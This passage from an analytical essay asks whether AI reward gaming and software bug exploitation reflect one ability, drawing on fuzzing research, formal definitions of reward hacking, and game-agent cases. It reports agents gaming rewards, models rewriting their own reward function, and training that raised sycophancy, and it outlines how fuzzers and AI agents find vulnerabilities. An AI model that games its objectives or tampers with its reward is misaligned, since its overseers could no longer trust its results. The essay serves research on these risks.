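η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it does not. q runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how the plan ranks against others from the same round. When a plan exploits a loophole, the simulation adds a rule that closes it, so the model has to look for another. The instructions never ask for loopholes.

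One setting rewards an airline passenger for reaching a destination cheaply. The trained model's plan used "hidden city" tickets, where a passenger books a cheaper flight to somewhere beyond their destination and gets off at the stopover. The plan also included taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final stop, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from such bookings. Liu and colleagues matched this one plan to nine of the ten fixes on their list.

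Across the 32 historical settings, the trained model rediscovered 61.25 percent of the known loopholes. The same number of plans from the untrained model covered 53.75 percent. The model could therefore find most of these loopholes without the additional training, probably in part because its earlier training data discussed such well-known loopholes. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one, with 60.60 percent against 52.10.

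Another result fits the idea of a general ability better. Models trained only on the historical settings found more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the settings that contained them. The gap was more than 15 percentage points for the best version, though picking the best version makes the gap look larger. Practice at finding loopholes in one set of written rules seems to help with others. SocioHack did not test whether it also helps with software.

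### Different knowledge, similar starting point

One objection to this view is that finding a legal loophole and controlling a corrupted program take different knowledge. A tax lawyer has to know how laws interact and how the authorities will respond, while the attacker on Dullien's server had to predict what a deletion routine would write into a particular memory cell. Few people could do both jobs, so success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

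Supporters can reply that both people begin by working out what a system does instead of what it is for. The lawyer looks at who qualifies for a tax break, and the attacker looks at where the number goes when a record is deleted. The specialised knowledge matters, but a language model that has read a lot of law and code may have much of it. Some evidence also suggests that spotting the opportunity is the hard part. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), *EVMbench*, a test of AI agents on 120 smart-contract flaws, concluded that discovery was the main bottleneck. But even when Huang and colleagues told their agents what type of flaw a contract had and which function contained it, the best agent captured only 43.7 percent of the original attacker's profit on average, so turning a known flaw into an attack is difficult as well.

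The results on business-logic flaws raise a more serious problem for the reply. Yang and colleagues tested agents on 132 real flaws after disguising the software's identity. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, found the target flaw in 23.11 percent of attempts. The most common reason for failure, in about 35 percent of unsuccessful attempts, was that the agent did not work out the intended rule. In the code-hosting program Gitea, for instance, GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects but never identified that the program should have stopped a collaborator with limited rights from obtaining an unpublished release. These figures understate what AI can do now, since each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5, other valid findings did not count, and safety filters blocked the newer GPT-6 Astra from a follow-up test.

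Even so, the Gitea failure points to a difference between the two abilities. To exploit a business-logic flaw on purpose, an attacker often has to understand what the system is for, because otherwise a successful attack looks like normal use. The CoastRunners agent didn't need to know that the race had a finish, because its score rose whenever it hit a target. An agent attacking a smart contract can likewise judge its success by its balance. The two abilities therefore look least alike when nothing measures success and the attacker has to recognise it.

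### A test that could separate the two claims

Comparing how well different models do at each task would not settle the matter, because a more capable model will tend to do better at both. A training experiment would be more informative. Researchers could make three copies of one model and train them on different tasks:

- Copy A gets tasks with badly chosen rewards but no bugs.
- Copy B gets tasks with sound rewards but buggy code.
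- Copy C gets ordinary tasks without either flaw.

They would then tell all three copies to look for flaws in new tasks, so that the test measured skill rather than willingness to cheat. A blind search should take about as long to find the new loopholes as the new bugs. If there is one ability, copy A should beat copy C at finding bugs, and copy B should beat copy C at finding loopholes. If there are two, each copy should improve only at what it practised.

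Existing experiments bear on this question but don't answer it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks also raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming in code from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. But these rates could have risen because the model became more willing to cheat rather than more able to. In the same paper, a detector trained on sycophancy was fairly good at spotting needlessly long answers, and vice versa, but detectors transferred poorly to and from code gaming. This suggests the model may represent gaming in code differently from the other two behaviours.

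*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews another experiment, from 2024, in which researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. In less than 1 percent of cases, the models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This goes beyond exploiting a bad rule to interfering with the system that applies it, but it may take more willingness than skill. The one-ability claim requires copy A to become better at finding flaws in ordinary software, and neither experiment measured that.

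## The view that neither kind tells us much about attacks on well-built systems

Someone can accept that the hide-and-seek agents exploited bugs and that the CoastRunners agent gamed its reward, and still doubt that either case is evidence about attacks on well-built systems. The agents found their tricks by trying an enormous number of things in software that nobody was protecting, where failed attempts had almost no consequences. If that is why they succeeded, it doesn't matter much whether the designer's mistake was in the reward or the code, because an attacker facing a hardened target lacks most of these advantages.

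### What the agents had that attackers may lack

Five conditions made the search easy. Whether an attacker has the same conditions depends largely on whether they can practise on a copy of the target.

| Condition | Older agents | Attacker with a private copy of the software | Attacker on someone else's live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huge numbers of cheap trials | Yes | Yes | No, attempts take time and leave traces |
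| Free restarts | Yes | Yes | No, a failed attempt may crash the target or alert its owner |
| A numerical score to guide the search | Yes | Partly, from crashes and from which code runs | Rarely |
| No defender reacting | Mostly | Yes, during practice | Depends on the owner |
| Software not built to resist attack | Yes | Not if the target is hardened | Not if the target is hardened |

The score matters because a game-playing algorithm learns from it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns nothing until they climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, dodge an enemy and climb up to a key. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an influential early algorithm called DQN still had a score of zero after 200 million frames, which is more than a month of continuous play. Random moves almost never reached the key, so the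 algorithm had nothing to learn from. Someone guessing passwords on a login page has a similar problem because every wrong guess brings the same message.

Later algorithms did much better at the same game. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes one that first explored a version in which the same moves always had the same result. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, its best attempt exploited a little-known bug, the "treasure room curse", which lets the player keep collecting gems worth 1,000 points each. The search in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* runs many copies of the game and replaces those that fail with clones of the most successful one. An attacker can't clone a company's live network just before an attack goes wrong and try again from there.

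The researchers sometimes blocked a trick after seeing it, somewhat as a defender would, but they also helped the agents. When the score in Montezuma's Revenge passed a million, it rolled over, and the software that ran the game treated this as a loss of a million points. *First return, then explore* (2020) explains that the researchers fixed the fault so that agents could learn to score higher. An attacker can't expect a target's owner to fix the bugs that get in the attacker's way.

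The sceptic's list is less convincing when the attacker can practise in private. Anyone can download open-source software, test attacks on it as often as they like, and approach the live system only once an attack works. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind by one of Anthropic's models. Each copy worked offline with a program's source code and could run the program freely, while a separate tool detected memory errors. Such a search has most of the older agents' advantages, but its targets include software that engineers have spent years hardening. Fuzzing shows how far blind search gets against software like that.

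### How a fuzzer works

Fuzzing feeds a program many varied inputs to find ones that make it fail. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, report that Google had been running fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other projects. A sceptic therefore has to accept that blind search can find real flaws outside games.

One of the best-known fuzzers is American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, written by Michal Zalewski. It is an evolutionary algorithm guided by coverage, meaning how much of the program's code its inputs have reached. AFL++'s *Technical Details* describes the procedure:

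1. AFL adds a little code at each point where the program can branch, so that every run leaves a record of the jumps it made between sections of code and roughly how often it made them.
2. AFL takes a file from a queue of saved inputs and alters it, for example by flipping bits, adding small numbers or splicing in part of another file.
3. It runs the program on the altered file and stops the run if it takes too long.
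4. If the run made a jump that no earlier run had made, or repeated one a markedly different number of times, AFL adds the file to the queue. Otherwise it throws the file away.
5. It sets aside any file that crashed the program, and returns to step 2.

Suppose one file sends the program through sections A, B, C, D and E in that order, and another sends it through A, B, C, A and E. AFL keeps the second file because the jumps from C to A and from A to E are new, even though the file reached no new section.

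This guidance makes a large difference. In a test on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to text files, the starting file triggered 163 different jumps. Blind changes to that file raised the total to 265, while AFL reached 2,597 in about as many runs.

The evolutionary algorithm that played Q\*bert worked in much the same way, but it built only on its highest-scoring networks, so it could easily settle on a mediocre strategy. In the submarine game Seaquest, for instance, Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that most runs produced an agent that dived to the bottom and shot left and right until its oxygen ran out. AFL has no score to maximise and keeps every file that does something new alongside the old ones, which suits a search for bugs better. Like the game agent, it can restart freely, because it can start the program once, pause it, and clone the paused copy for each test.

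The two kinds of search are similar enough that fuzzers can play video games. Antithesis, a software-testing company, says its fuzzer can beat a Mario game in about 45 minutes on an ordinary workstation and occasionally slips through a wall. The fuzzer's only hints are Mario's level and coordinates. *IJON*, a research extension of the fuzzer AFL, also completed Super Mario Bros. after people added hints to the game's code. In both cases, people supplied some of the guidance that a game-playing agent gets from its score.

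### Making images from the word "hello"

In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski demonstrated what coverage can do. He had AFL test a program that opens JPEG images, giving it only a text file containing the word "hello" and no information about image formats. The program rejected the file because a JPEG has to begin with two particular bytes. Within about a millisecond, AFL had tried the correct first byte. The program still rejected the file but took a slightly different path through its code, so AFL saved the file and altered it further. It found the second byte almost immediately. After six hours on eight processor cores and several hundred million runs, AFL had produced a valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

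This worked because the program checks an image one piece at a time, and each correct piece changes which code runs. Zalewski also gives an example that would defeat AFL, a program that compares part of the file with a secret phrase of 14 characters in a single step. If the program checked the characters separately, and each could take 256 values, AFL would need at most:

14 × 256 = 3,584 guesses

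When the program checks all of them at once, the number of possibilities is:

256¹⁴ ≈ 5 × 10³³

The phrase is the same in both cases, but only the first check gives credit for being partly right.

The demonstration also relied on very fast trials. At one attempt per second against someone else's server, 300 million attempts would take more than nine years.

### Why each new bug costs more

Böhme and Falk studied how much an attacker gains from extra computing power. They ran two popular fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They then simulated running hundreds of machines together by shortening all the recorded times in proportion, as if the fuzzer had been that much faster. This overstates the benefit of extra machines, because real machines lose time sharing what they find.

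More machines found the same bugs much faster. Crashes that took one machine almost six hours would take 512 machines less than a minute. But finding each additional bug required exponentially more machines. For Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

To explain this, Böhme and Falk use a simple model. Let p₁ be the probability that a random input triggers the first bug, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on. After n inputs, the expected number of bugs found is:

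[1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ] + [1 − (1 − p₂)ⁿ] + …

Each bracket is close to 0 when n is much smaller than 1/p and close to 1 when n is much larger. If a program has a few common bugs and many rare ones, the number of inputs needed to find each new bug rises exponentially. For example, if each bug is half as likely as the one before, doubling the number of inputs finds only about one more bug.

A worked example shows how misleading an easy target can be. Suppose that a program's bugs have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that there are two copies of the program. Nobody has ever tested the first copy. Defenders have fuzzed the second and fixed the 40 most common bugs, which takes roughly 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, inputs. An attacker then tries a million inputs on each:

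- Untested copy: log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bugs
- Hardened copy: 1,000,000 × (2⁻⁴¹ + 2⁻⁴² + …) = 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 0.000001 bugs

Using the same fuzzer and the same effort on both copies, an attacker finds about 20 bugs in one but has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any in the hardened one. To have a good chance of finding a bug there, the attacker needs about a trillion inputs, as many as the defenders used.

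Q\*bert and the hide-and-seek arena are much more like the untested copy. Even if we knew exactly how long a search took to find their bugs, we could not work out how long it would take on a hardened target, because that depends on how rare the target's remaining bugs are.

In a hypothetical example from Böhme and Falk, Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so Google uses 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five more. An attacker running the same fuzzer for a month would then need 250 million machines to find at most another five. On these assumptions, a well-funded defender who searches first has a large lead. However, the attacker may need only one of those five bugs, and has no reason to use the same fuzzer.

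### Agents that test games

The famous game cases were selected for being surprising, so they tell us little about how reliably trained agents find exploits. Studios that use such agents to test their games provide better evidence. They have good reason to automate the work, because testing the shooter Battlefield V by hand would take about half a million hours, according to *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023). In *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (2019), tester agents rivalled human testers at finding 45 bugs in three purpose-built games.

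*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the games company Electronic Arts on a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. The researchers trained an agent to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper, because a shot that nearly always goes in may reveal a weakness that players would exploit. Ordinary reinforcement learning soon found such shots but kept finding the same ones. Of 20 separate training runs, nine ended with one type of shot from the left of the goal and 11 with a backhand from the right.

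To solve this, the researchers trained agents one after another and changed the reward each time. A new agent got no reward for scoring if an earlier agent had scored with the same type of shot from within two metres of the same place. On a single PC, ten rounds took 14 hours and 30 rounds took 48. In the first trial, six of the agents' strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in long manual sessions. Some agents also learned to score without shooting, which the researchers had not expected.

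These results show that the older cases weren't flukes. A trained agent can find exploits in a commercial game within days, on hardware a hobbyist could own. But six exploits that match known ones don't show that agents find what people miss, and the conditions again favored the agent. Fuchs and colleagues rewarded their agent for moving the puck closer to the net and for each shot's estimated chance of going in, as well as for goals. They also had to define what counted as a new strategy, because without that rule the search returned to the two easiest answers.

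### Search guided by understanding

The main reply to the sceptic is that the rising effort needed to find each new bug is a feature of blind search. In Böhme and Falk's formula, the probabilities depend on how the fuzzer chooses its inputs as well as on the program. A bug that random changes would trigger once in a trillion tries may be easy to find for someone who reads the code and works out what would trigger it. Böhme and Falk themselves conclude that when a fuzzer stops finding bugs, the way to find more is to make the fuzzer smarter, not to add machines.

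A flaw in the video library FFmpeg shows why understanding might help. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices, but it also uses the number 65,535 to mark positions that belong to no slice. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, one gets the reserved number, and FFmpeg mistakes an empty position for part of that slice and writes outside the proper area of memory. Mythos Preview found this flaw even though people had fuzzed FFmpeg heavily and, according to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

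Coverage is little help in finding a flaw like this, because the same line runs whether a frame has ten slices or 60,000. AFL does count repeated jumps, but it treats all counts of 128 or more as the same, so a file with 60,000 slices would look no more promising than one with 200. Someone who understands the code can see which number causes the trouble and build the frame directly.

Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, built a system around this kind of reasoning. They give an AI agent a known bug and ask it to work out the cause, look for the same mistake elsewhere, and write code to test each suspicion. One old bug in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, came from storing a count in a space too small for it. The agent found the same mistake in a different component and triggered it with two tables of 33,000 entries each, written in another language, WebAssembly. A fuzzer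 making random changes to the old test file would have had almost no chance of finding it. In about a month, the system found 40 bugs in V8, including three that others had already reported. In *Code-Augur* (2026), fuzzing alone found a few fairly shallow bugs, while AI models found many more in the same programs by reading the code.

It is less clear whether these systems avoid the rising cost or only start from a better position. At its highest effort setting, Park and Yun's full system found three bugs for $986 and nine for $2,846, about the same price per bug. A simpler version found eight for $994 and still eight for $1,189. These bug counts are too small to show a trend. The system also relied on being shown old bugs. Without them, it found at most one bug for roughly $1,000, so some of its success came from the published work of earlier bug hunters.

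The blog post *ffmpeg just got 21 zero days for 1k* (2026) reports that an agent built by the security firm depthfirst found 21 unknown flaws in FFmpeg for about $1,000, after Anthropic had spent ten times as much searching the same code. This hints that bugs are not quickly becoming scarcer, since we would then expect the later search to cost more. However, most of Anthropic's findings were still secret, so the two searches may have found some of the same flaws, and depthfirst may simply have had a better method. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each improvement in AI makes some bugs easy to find and exposes a new set of harder ones behind them. AISLE is a security company with a commercial interest in the matter, but we would expect this pattern if understanding changes which bugs are rare without making all of them common.

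Researchers could measure this directly by giving one model a hardened program and a budget of $1,000, then $2,000, then $4,000 and so on, and counting the different bugs it had found at each level, with a fuzzer running alongside for comparison. If every doubling of the budget added about the same number of bugs, the model would have the same kind of diminishing returns as the fuzzer, though perhaps at a far lower cost. If the total roughly doubled each time, the model would avoid those diminishing returns, at least until the program began to run out of bugs. The test should include programs with no public history of similar bugs, and flaws that do not cause a crash, since a model might do well only where it has old examples or a reliable signal of success.

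We can't predict from the older agents how such a test would turn out. They show that a search with enough trials and a score that guides it will find flaws in software that nobody has hardened, and fuzzing shows that a similar search can also find some in hardened software. Neither result requires the skill of working out from a system's design where it is likely to fail. The Q\*bert network usually couldn't repeat its exploit after a short delay at the start of the game. That is a good reason not to treat it as an early hacker, but it isn't evidence that an AI able to read and reason about code will have the same limits.

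## Whether the two kinds can be told apart

Anyone who counts only bug exploitation as evidence about future hackers needs a way to tell it from reward gaming. This is easy in the clearest cases. The CoastRunners boat was gaming its reward, since it scored from targets that worked properly, while the hide-and-seek ramp that went through a solid wall involved a bug. Theorists have also formalized the distinction in a way that handles simple examples well. But many of the cases people cite are harder to classify, and sensible ways of sorting them give different answers.

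### A fault in the reward or a fault in the rules

Reward gaming comes from a difference between the implemented reward function R and the intended one, while bug exploitation comes from a fault in the transition rule T, which determines what happens after each action.

To compare two versions of a task, we can ask whether they ever disagree about which of two policies is better. Let J(A; R, T) be the total reward that policy A earns on average under reward function R and transition rule T. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions R and R′ hackable if they rank some pair of policies, A and B, in opposite orders:

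J(A; R, T) > J(B; R, T), but J(A; R′, T) < J(B; R′, T)

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a parallel definition for transition rules. Here R stays the same and T changes, and the rules T and T′ are exploitable if, for some A and B:

J(A; R, T) > J(B; R, T), but J(A; R, T′) < J(B; R, T′)

Two imaginary racing games illustrate the definitions. Each lasts at most 50 steps. In the coin race, finishing gives a reward of 10, and a coin that keeps reappearing gives 1 per step to an agent that circles around it. The designer wants agents to finish and doesn't care about coins. In the wall race, finishing gives a reward of 10 minus 0.1 for each step. The intended route takes 20 steps. Another takes 3 because it goes through a wall where the programmer forgot a collision check. If the wall were solid, an agent on that route would push against it until time ran out.

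| Game | Policy | Total as implemented | Total as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin race | Finish | 10 | 10 |
| Coin race | Circle the coin | 50 × 1 = 50 | 0 |
| Wall race | Honest route | 10 − 20 × 0.1 = 8 | 8 |
| Wall race | Through the wall | 10 − 3 × 0.1 = 9.7 | −50 × 0.1 = −5 |

In both games as implemented, the wrong policy scores highest. In the coin race, the intended reward function would make finishing the race score highest without changing anything that happens in the game. In the wall race, the reward function is fine, and making the wall solid changes which policy scores highest.

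However, the designer could also repair each game by changing the other part. If the coin appeared only once, circling would earn 1 point and finishing would earn more, even with the same reward function. If the reward function subtracted 100 points for going through the wall, the shortcut would earn −90.3, and agents would take the intended route even though the hole was still there. We therefore can't tell which part is at fault just by watching the agent. We also need to know what the designer intended, for example that walls should be solid and that coins should reappear.

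Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever produces its reward, such as the memory that stores it. Other researchers had distinguished this from gaming a reward without tampering. Skalse and colleagues call that distinction "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise every kind of tampering whose effects show up in the state of the environment.

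### Turning one fault into the other on paper

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every exploitable pair of transition rules yields a hackable pair of reward functions. The wall race shows how the proof works.

It starts by counting how often a policy takes each action in each situation. A policy's total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action. The proof uses the counts for the transition rule under which the wall holds, and defines a second reward function from them:

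R′ for a move = times the shortcut policy makes it − times the honest policy makes it

Suppose the two routes have no moves in common, and ignore the discount that the paper applies to later rewards. The honest policy makes 20 different moves once each, so R′ gives −1 for each of them. The shortcut policy makes two moves to reach the wall, worth 1 each, and then pushes against it 48 times, so R′ gives 48 for every push. The totals are:

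- Honest route: 20 × (−1) = −20
- Shortcut: 2 × 1 + 48 × 48 = 2,306

With a solid wall, the original reward function gives the honest route 8 and the shortcut −5, while R′ gives the shortcut the higher total, so the two reward functions are hackable. The same method works for any exploitable pair because the gap between the totals under R′ is a sum of squares, which is positive whenever the two policies behave differently.

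The converse fails, because some bad rewards have no counterpart among faulty transition rules. For example, if an agent has two buttons, one reward function could give 1 for every press of the left button and another could give 1 for every press of the right. The two functions rank an agent that always presses left and an agent that always presses right in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But no change to the transition rule could reverse the ranking under either function, because each agent keeps pressing the same button wherever it ends up.

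The theorem doesn't support the conclusion that bug exploitation is just a special case of reward gaming. Nobody wrote R′, and no designer would, since it rewards an agent for pushing against a wall. The proof requires only that some reward function, however strange, reverses the ranking, so it isn't evidence about the mistakes designers make.

The paper compares an agent's world model, meaning its approximation of its environment, with the environment itself. An agent that exploits an error in its world model does worse than it expected when it acts for real, whereas one that exploits a missing collision check does get through the wall, because the missing check is part of the environment. Someone can apply the same formula to intended and implemented rules, but the results then mean something else.

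This matters for the paper's more practical result, about how far ahead an agent can safely plan with an inaccurate model. Let δ be the largest difference between the model and reality on any single move, from 0 if they agree exactly to 1 if they never give the same outcome. Let ε be the largest disagreement in ranking that the designer will tolerate, when each step pays between 0 and 1. Planning is safe if the horizon h, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, satisfies:

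h < √(ε / δ)

With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, the agent can plan up to 100 steps ahead. But a missing collision check makes one move completely wrong, so δ = 1 even if the rest of the game is perfect. In that case, the paper's more exact bound guarantees safety for a horizon of only 1 + ε, or two steps. The result suits learned models, which are often slightly wrong in many places, much better than software that is correct except for one such bug.

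### Why almost every imperfect task qualifies

The definitions are also very easy to satisfy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are hackable unless one is constant or both rank every policy identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same for transition rules. We learn little about a task by calling it hackable or exploitable in this sense, because nearly every imperfect task is. The label also doesn't show that an optimizer will find the bad policy.

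If the agent is limited to a fixed list of policies, a simplified reward can be harmless, meaning that it never leads the agent to prefer a worse outcome. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. Rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is harmless in this sense. Rewarding it only for the attic is not, because the robot then prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both other rooms. Apart from some unusual lists, every fixed list of policies has at least one harmless simplified reward. The 2026 paper shows that no such guarantee holds for transition rules. Changing a transition rule can alter where the agent is at every later step, whereas changing a reward alters only what each move is worth.

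A less strict definition, given by Laidlaw and colleagues in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), comes closer to what people usually worry about. The implemented reward must first be a reasonable target, meaning that it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose ordinary players of the coin race collect a few coins and usually finish, and those who finish tend to score higher. The reward then looks reasonable, but an agent that maximises it circles forever and achieves nothing the designer values. This definition measures whether optimisation did any harm, but applying it still requires someone to specify the true reward.

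### Which part the researchers repaired

The formal distinction depends on what the researchers intended, so we need a practical way to find that out. One way is to look at what they fixed, which is how Dharna and colleagues sort their cases. Researchers who rewrote the reward presumably thought it was at fault.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II that produced two strange behaviours. Each learning agent controls one unit, a soldier or vehicle, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. According to *SMAClite* (2023), the agents share a reward for every point of health or shields they remove from the enemy. The researchers scaled this reward so that an episode should earn at most 20.

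But the units of one race in the game, the Protoss, regrow their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to leave these units alive when they could have killed them, wait for the shields to recover, and shoot the shields down again. Suppose an enemy army has 100 points of health and 100 of shields, and ignore any bonuses. Destroying it once earns a reward of 20, but each extra round of removing the shields earns another 10. This is reward gaming, because the shields are supposed to regrow and the fault was in rewarding damage.

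Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, described the other behaviour, which appeared in early experiments where rewards rose and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they could control their units. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought competently on their behalf. The researchers changed the environment so that the AI no longer took over, which suggests that the behaviour was bug exploitation. But Dharna and colleagues say they would have classified the same behaviour as exploiting the reward if the researchers had instead penalised agents for handing over control. Under this test, the classification can depend on which repair was more convenient.

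Sometimes researchers repair both parts, as with the hiders who ran away forever, or neither. Dharna and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an agent learned to control the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor. The agent kept the plasma stable partly by using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The researchers removed those coils from the agent's control and trained it again. This repair fixed the problem, but it too left open whether the agent had exploited a bug or gamed a flawed reward. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, said that reinforcement learning exploits whatever it can "without the notion of whether it's a bug or whether it's intended".

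### Whether the agent reached a forbidden state

Another test is whether the agent reached a state that the designer meant to rule out, as in Dullien's account of exploits. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on what anyone did afterwards. It gives the right answer for the two races and for the StarCraft shields, where the agent never reached a state that the game doesn't allow.

A Minecraft agent makes the test look less decisive. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes how researchers trained a model to imitate people in online videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. This usually takes even skilled players more than 20 minutes, so the researchers rewarded each item needed along the way. For example, a crafting table earned 1 point and an iron pickaxe earned 4.

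Dharna and colleagues report that the agent found a glitch they call phantom crafting. The agent clicked on an item in the game's recipe book and closed the inventory before the game had laid out the ingredients. The item then appeared in the inventory, although the agent had not made it or used any materials. The agent couldn't do anything with the item, and the game didn't record it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as obtained.

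The formal distinction assumes that the fault is in either R or T, but here it was in both. The agent had reached a state that Minecraft's makers presumably meant to be impossible, which looks like bug exploitation. But the bug gave it only a useless picture of a crafting table. The picture earned points only because the reward function checked whether the item had appeared, not whether the game had recorded it as crafted. Fixing either the bug or the reward function would have ended the trick.

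It is unclear how much this glitch mattered. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected it was the main reason agents trained from the general model failed to learn even what they needed to make a pickaxe. Yet *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that such an agent got as far as making furnaces and mining iron ore, and attributes its failure to the low chance that it would try smelting the ore. An agent needs a working pickaxe to mine stone, so this one can't have relied entirely on phantom items. The two accounts may describe different training runs. The most successful agent started from a version of the model with extra training on the early stages of the game. It did not pick up the glitch and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of its games.

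The NetHack agent that ate a mould and hallucinated the Oracle raises a different difficulty, because the trick took some skill, as *Motif* (2023) explains. The agent had to survive thousands of turns before it met a yellow mould, and then avoid attacking the monster that would turn into the Oracle, even if the monster attacked first. The environment gave the agent 50 points for the false Oracle.

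Everything the agent did was legal in NetHack, where hallucinogenic moulds are an ordinary hazard. The researchers also fixed the reward in a version of the task that counts success only when the agent isn't hallucinating. Agents trained by the same method could still complete that version, though less often. The case is therefore reward gaming by both tests.

This mistake differs from the one in CoastRunners, where the researchers chose the wrong thing to reward. Here the goal of reaching the Oracle was right, but the checker, the code that tests whether the agent has succeeded, checked how a character appeared instead of who it was. That makes the fault a bug, even though it is in R.

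Faults in T can also come from either choosing a bad rule or coding a good rule badly. In hide-and-seek, box surfing exploited a badly chosen movement rule, and the ramp trick exploited badly coded physics. The distinction between R and T is therefore not the same as the more familiar one between bad rules and bad code.

The NetHack case also shows the difference between a task that an agent could hack and one that an agent does hack. The agent's reward came from the environment and from a language model's judgment of which game messages looked like progress. The checker was equally faulty in every case, but agents trained only on the environment's reward did not find the trick. When the researchers reworded their instructions to the language model without really changing their meaning, the agent instead learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

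### Whose intention counts

Whether a state was forbidden depends on whose standards apply. StarCraft's makers consider it normal for the built-in AI to control a unit, but this defeated the purpose of the researchers' experiment. The agents that left the battle were therefore exploiting a bug by the researchers' standards but not by the game makers'.

In another case that Dharna and colleagues recount, nobody made the rules, because the experiment ran on a real circuit board. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal, with a target of 25,000 cycles per second. They left out capacitors, which such circuits usually need, to see whether evolution would use physical properties that an engineer would overlook. Their scoring function rewarded producing any signal, getting close to the right frequency, and holding it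 steadily.

One circuit earned an almost perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the metal tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The scoring function sampled the signal for only 2 milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio waves looked steady enough over that period.

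Bird and Layzell's case is reward gaming, although it involved something outside the circuit that nobody had thought about. The transition rule is physics, which doesn't have bugs, so the fault must be in the scoring. One could argue that the researchers had imagined a circuit cut off from its surroundings, so their intended rules differed from the actual ones. But then every fact about the world that a designer overlooks would count as a bug. It would also be odd to say that Bird and Layzell had ruled out unexpected physical effects when they were looking for them.

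An agent that learned to play the shooting game Doom is close to the opposite case. Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate the game, then trained the agent entirely inside the imitation. In some of their early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the agent could put it out by moving. The researchers warned that such a policy would fail in the real game, which doesn't work this way. The agent had an unusual advantage because it could observe the imitation's internal state, which the researchers compared to seeing the game engine's memory and not just the screen.

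The fault is clearly in T, and the case fits the 2026 definition of exploitable models because the learned model differs from the real game. The fault arose because the network predicted badly in situations unlike those it had learned from, not because a programmer made a coding error or forgot to forbid something. The case counts as bug exploitation only if we take the real game as the intended rules, which seems reasonable because the researchers were trying to copy it. It is still weak evidence about hacking, since the trick works only against the copy. An attacker who practised on an inaccurate copy of a company's network would have the same problem.

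| Case | Where the fault lies | By the intentions of whoever made the game | By the researchers' intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, regrowing shields | R | Reward gaming | Reward gaming |
| StarCraft, leaving the battle | T | Reward gaming | Bug exploitation |
| NetHack, hallucinated Oracle | R | Reward gaming | Bug exploitation |
| Minecraft, phantom crafting | R and T | Bug exploitation | Bug exploitation |
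| Evolved radio | R | Nobody made the rules | Reward gaming |
| Doom, vanishing fireballs | T | Bug exploitation | Bug exploitation |

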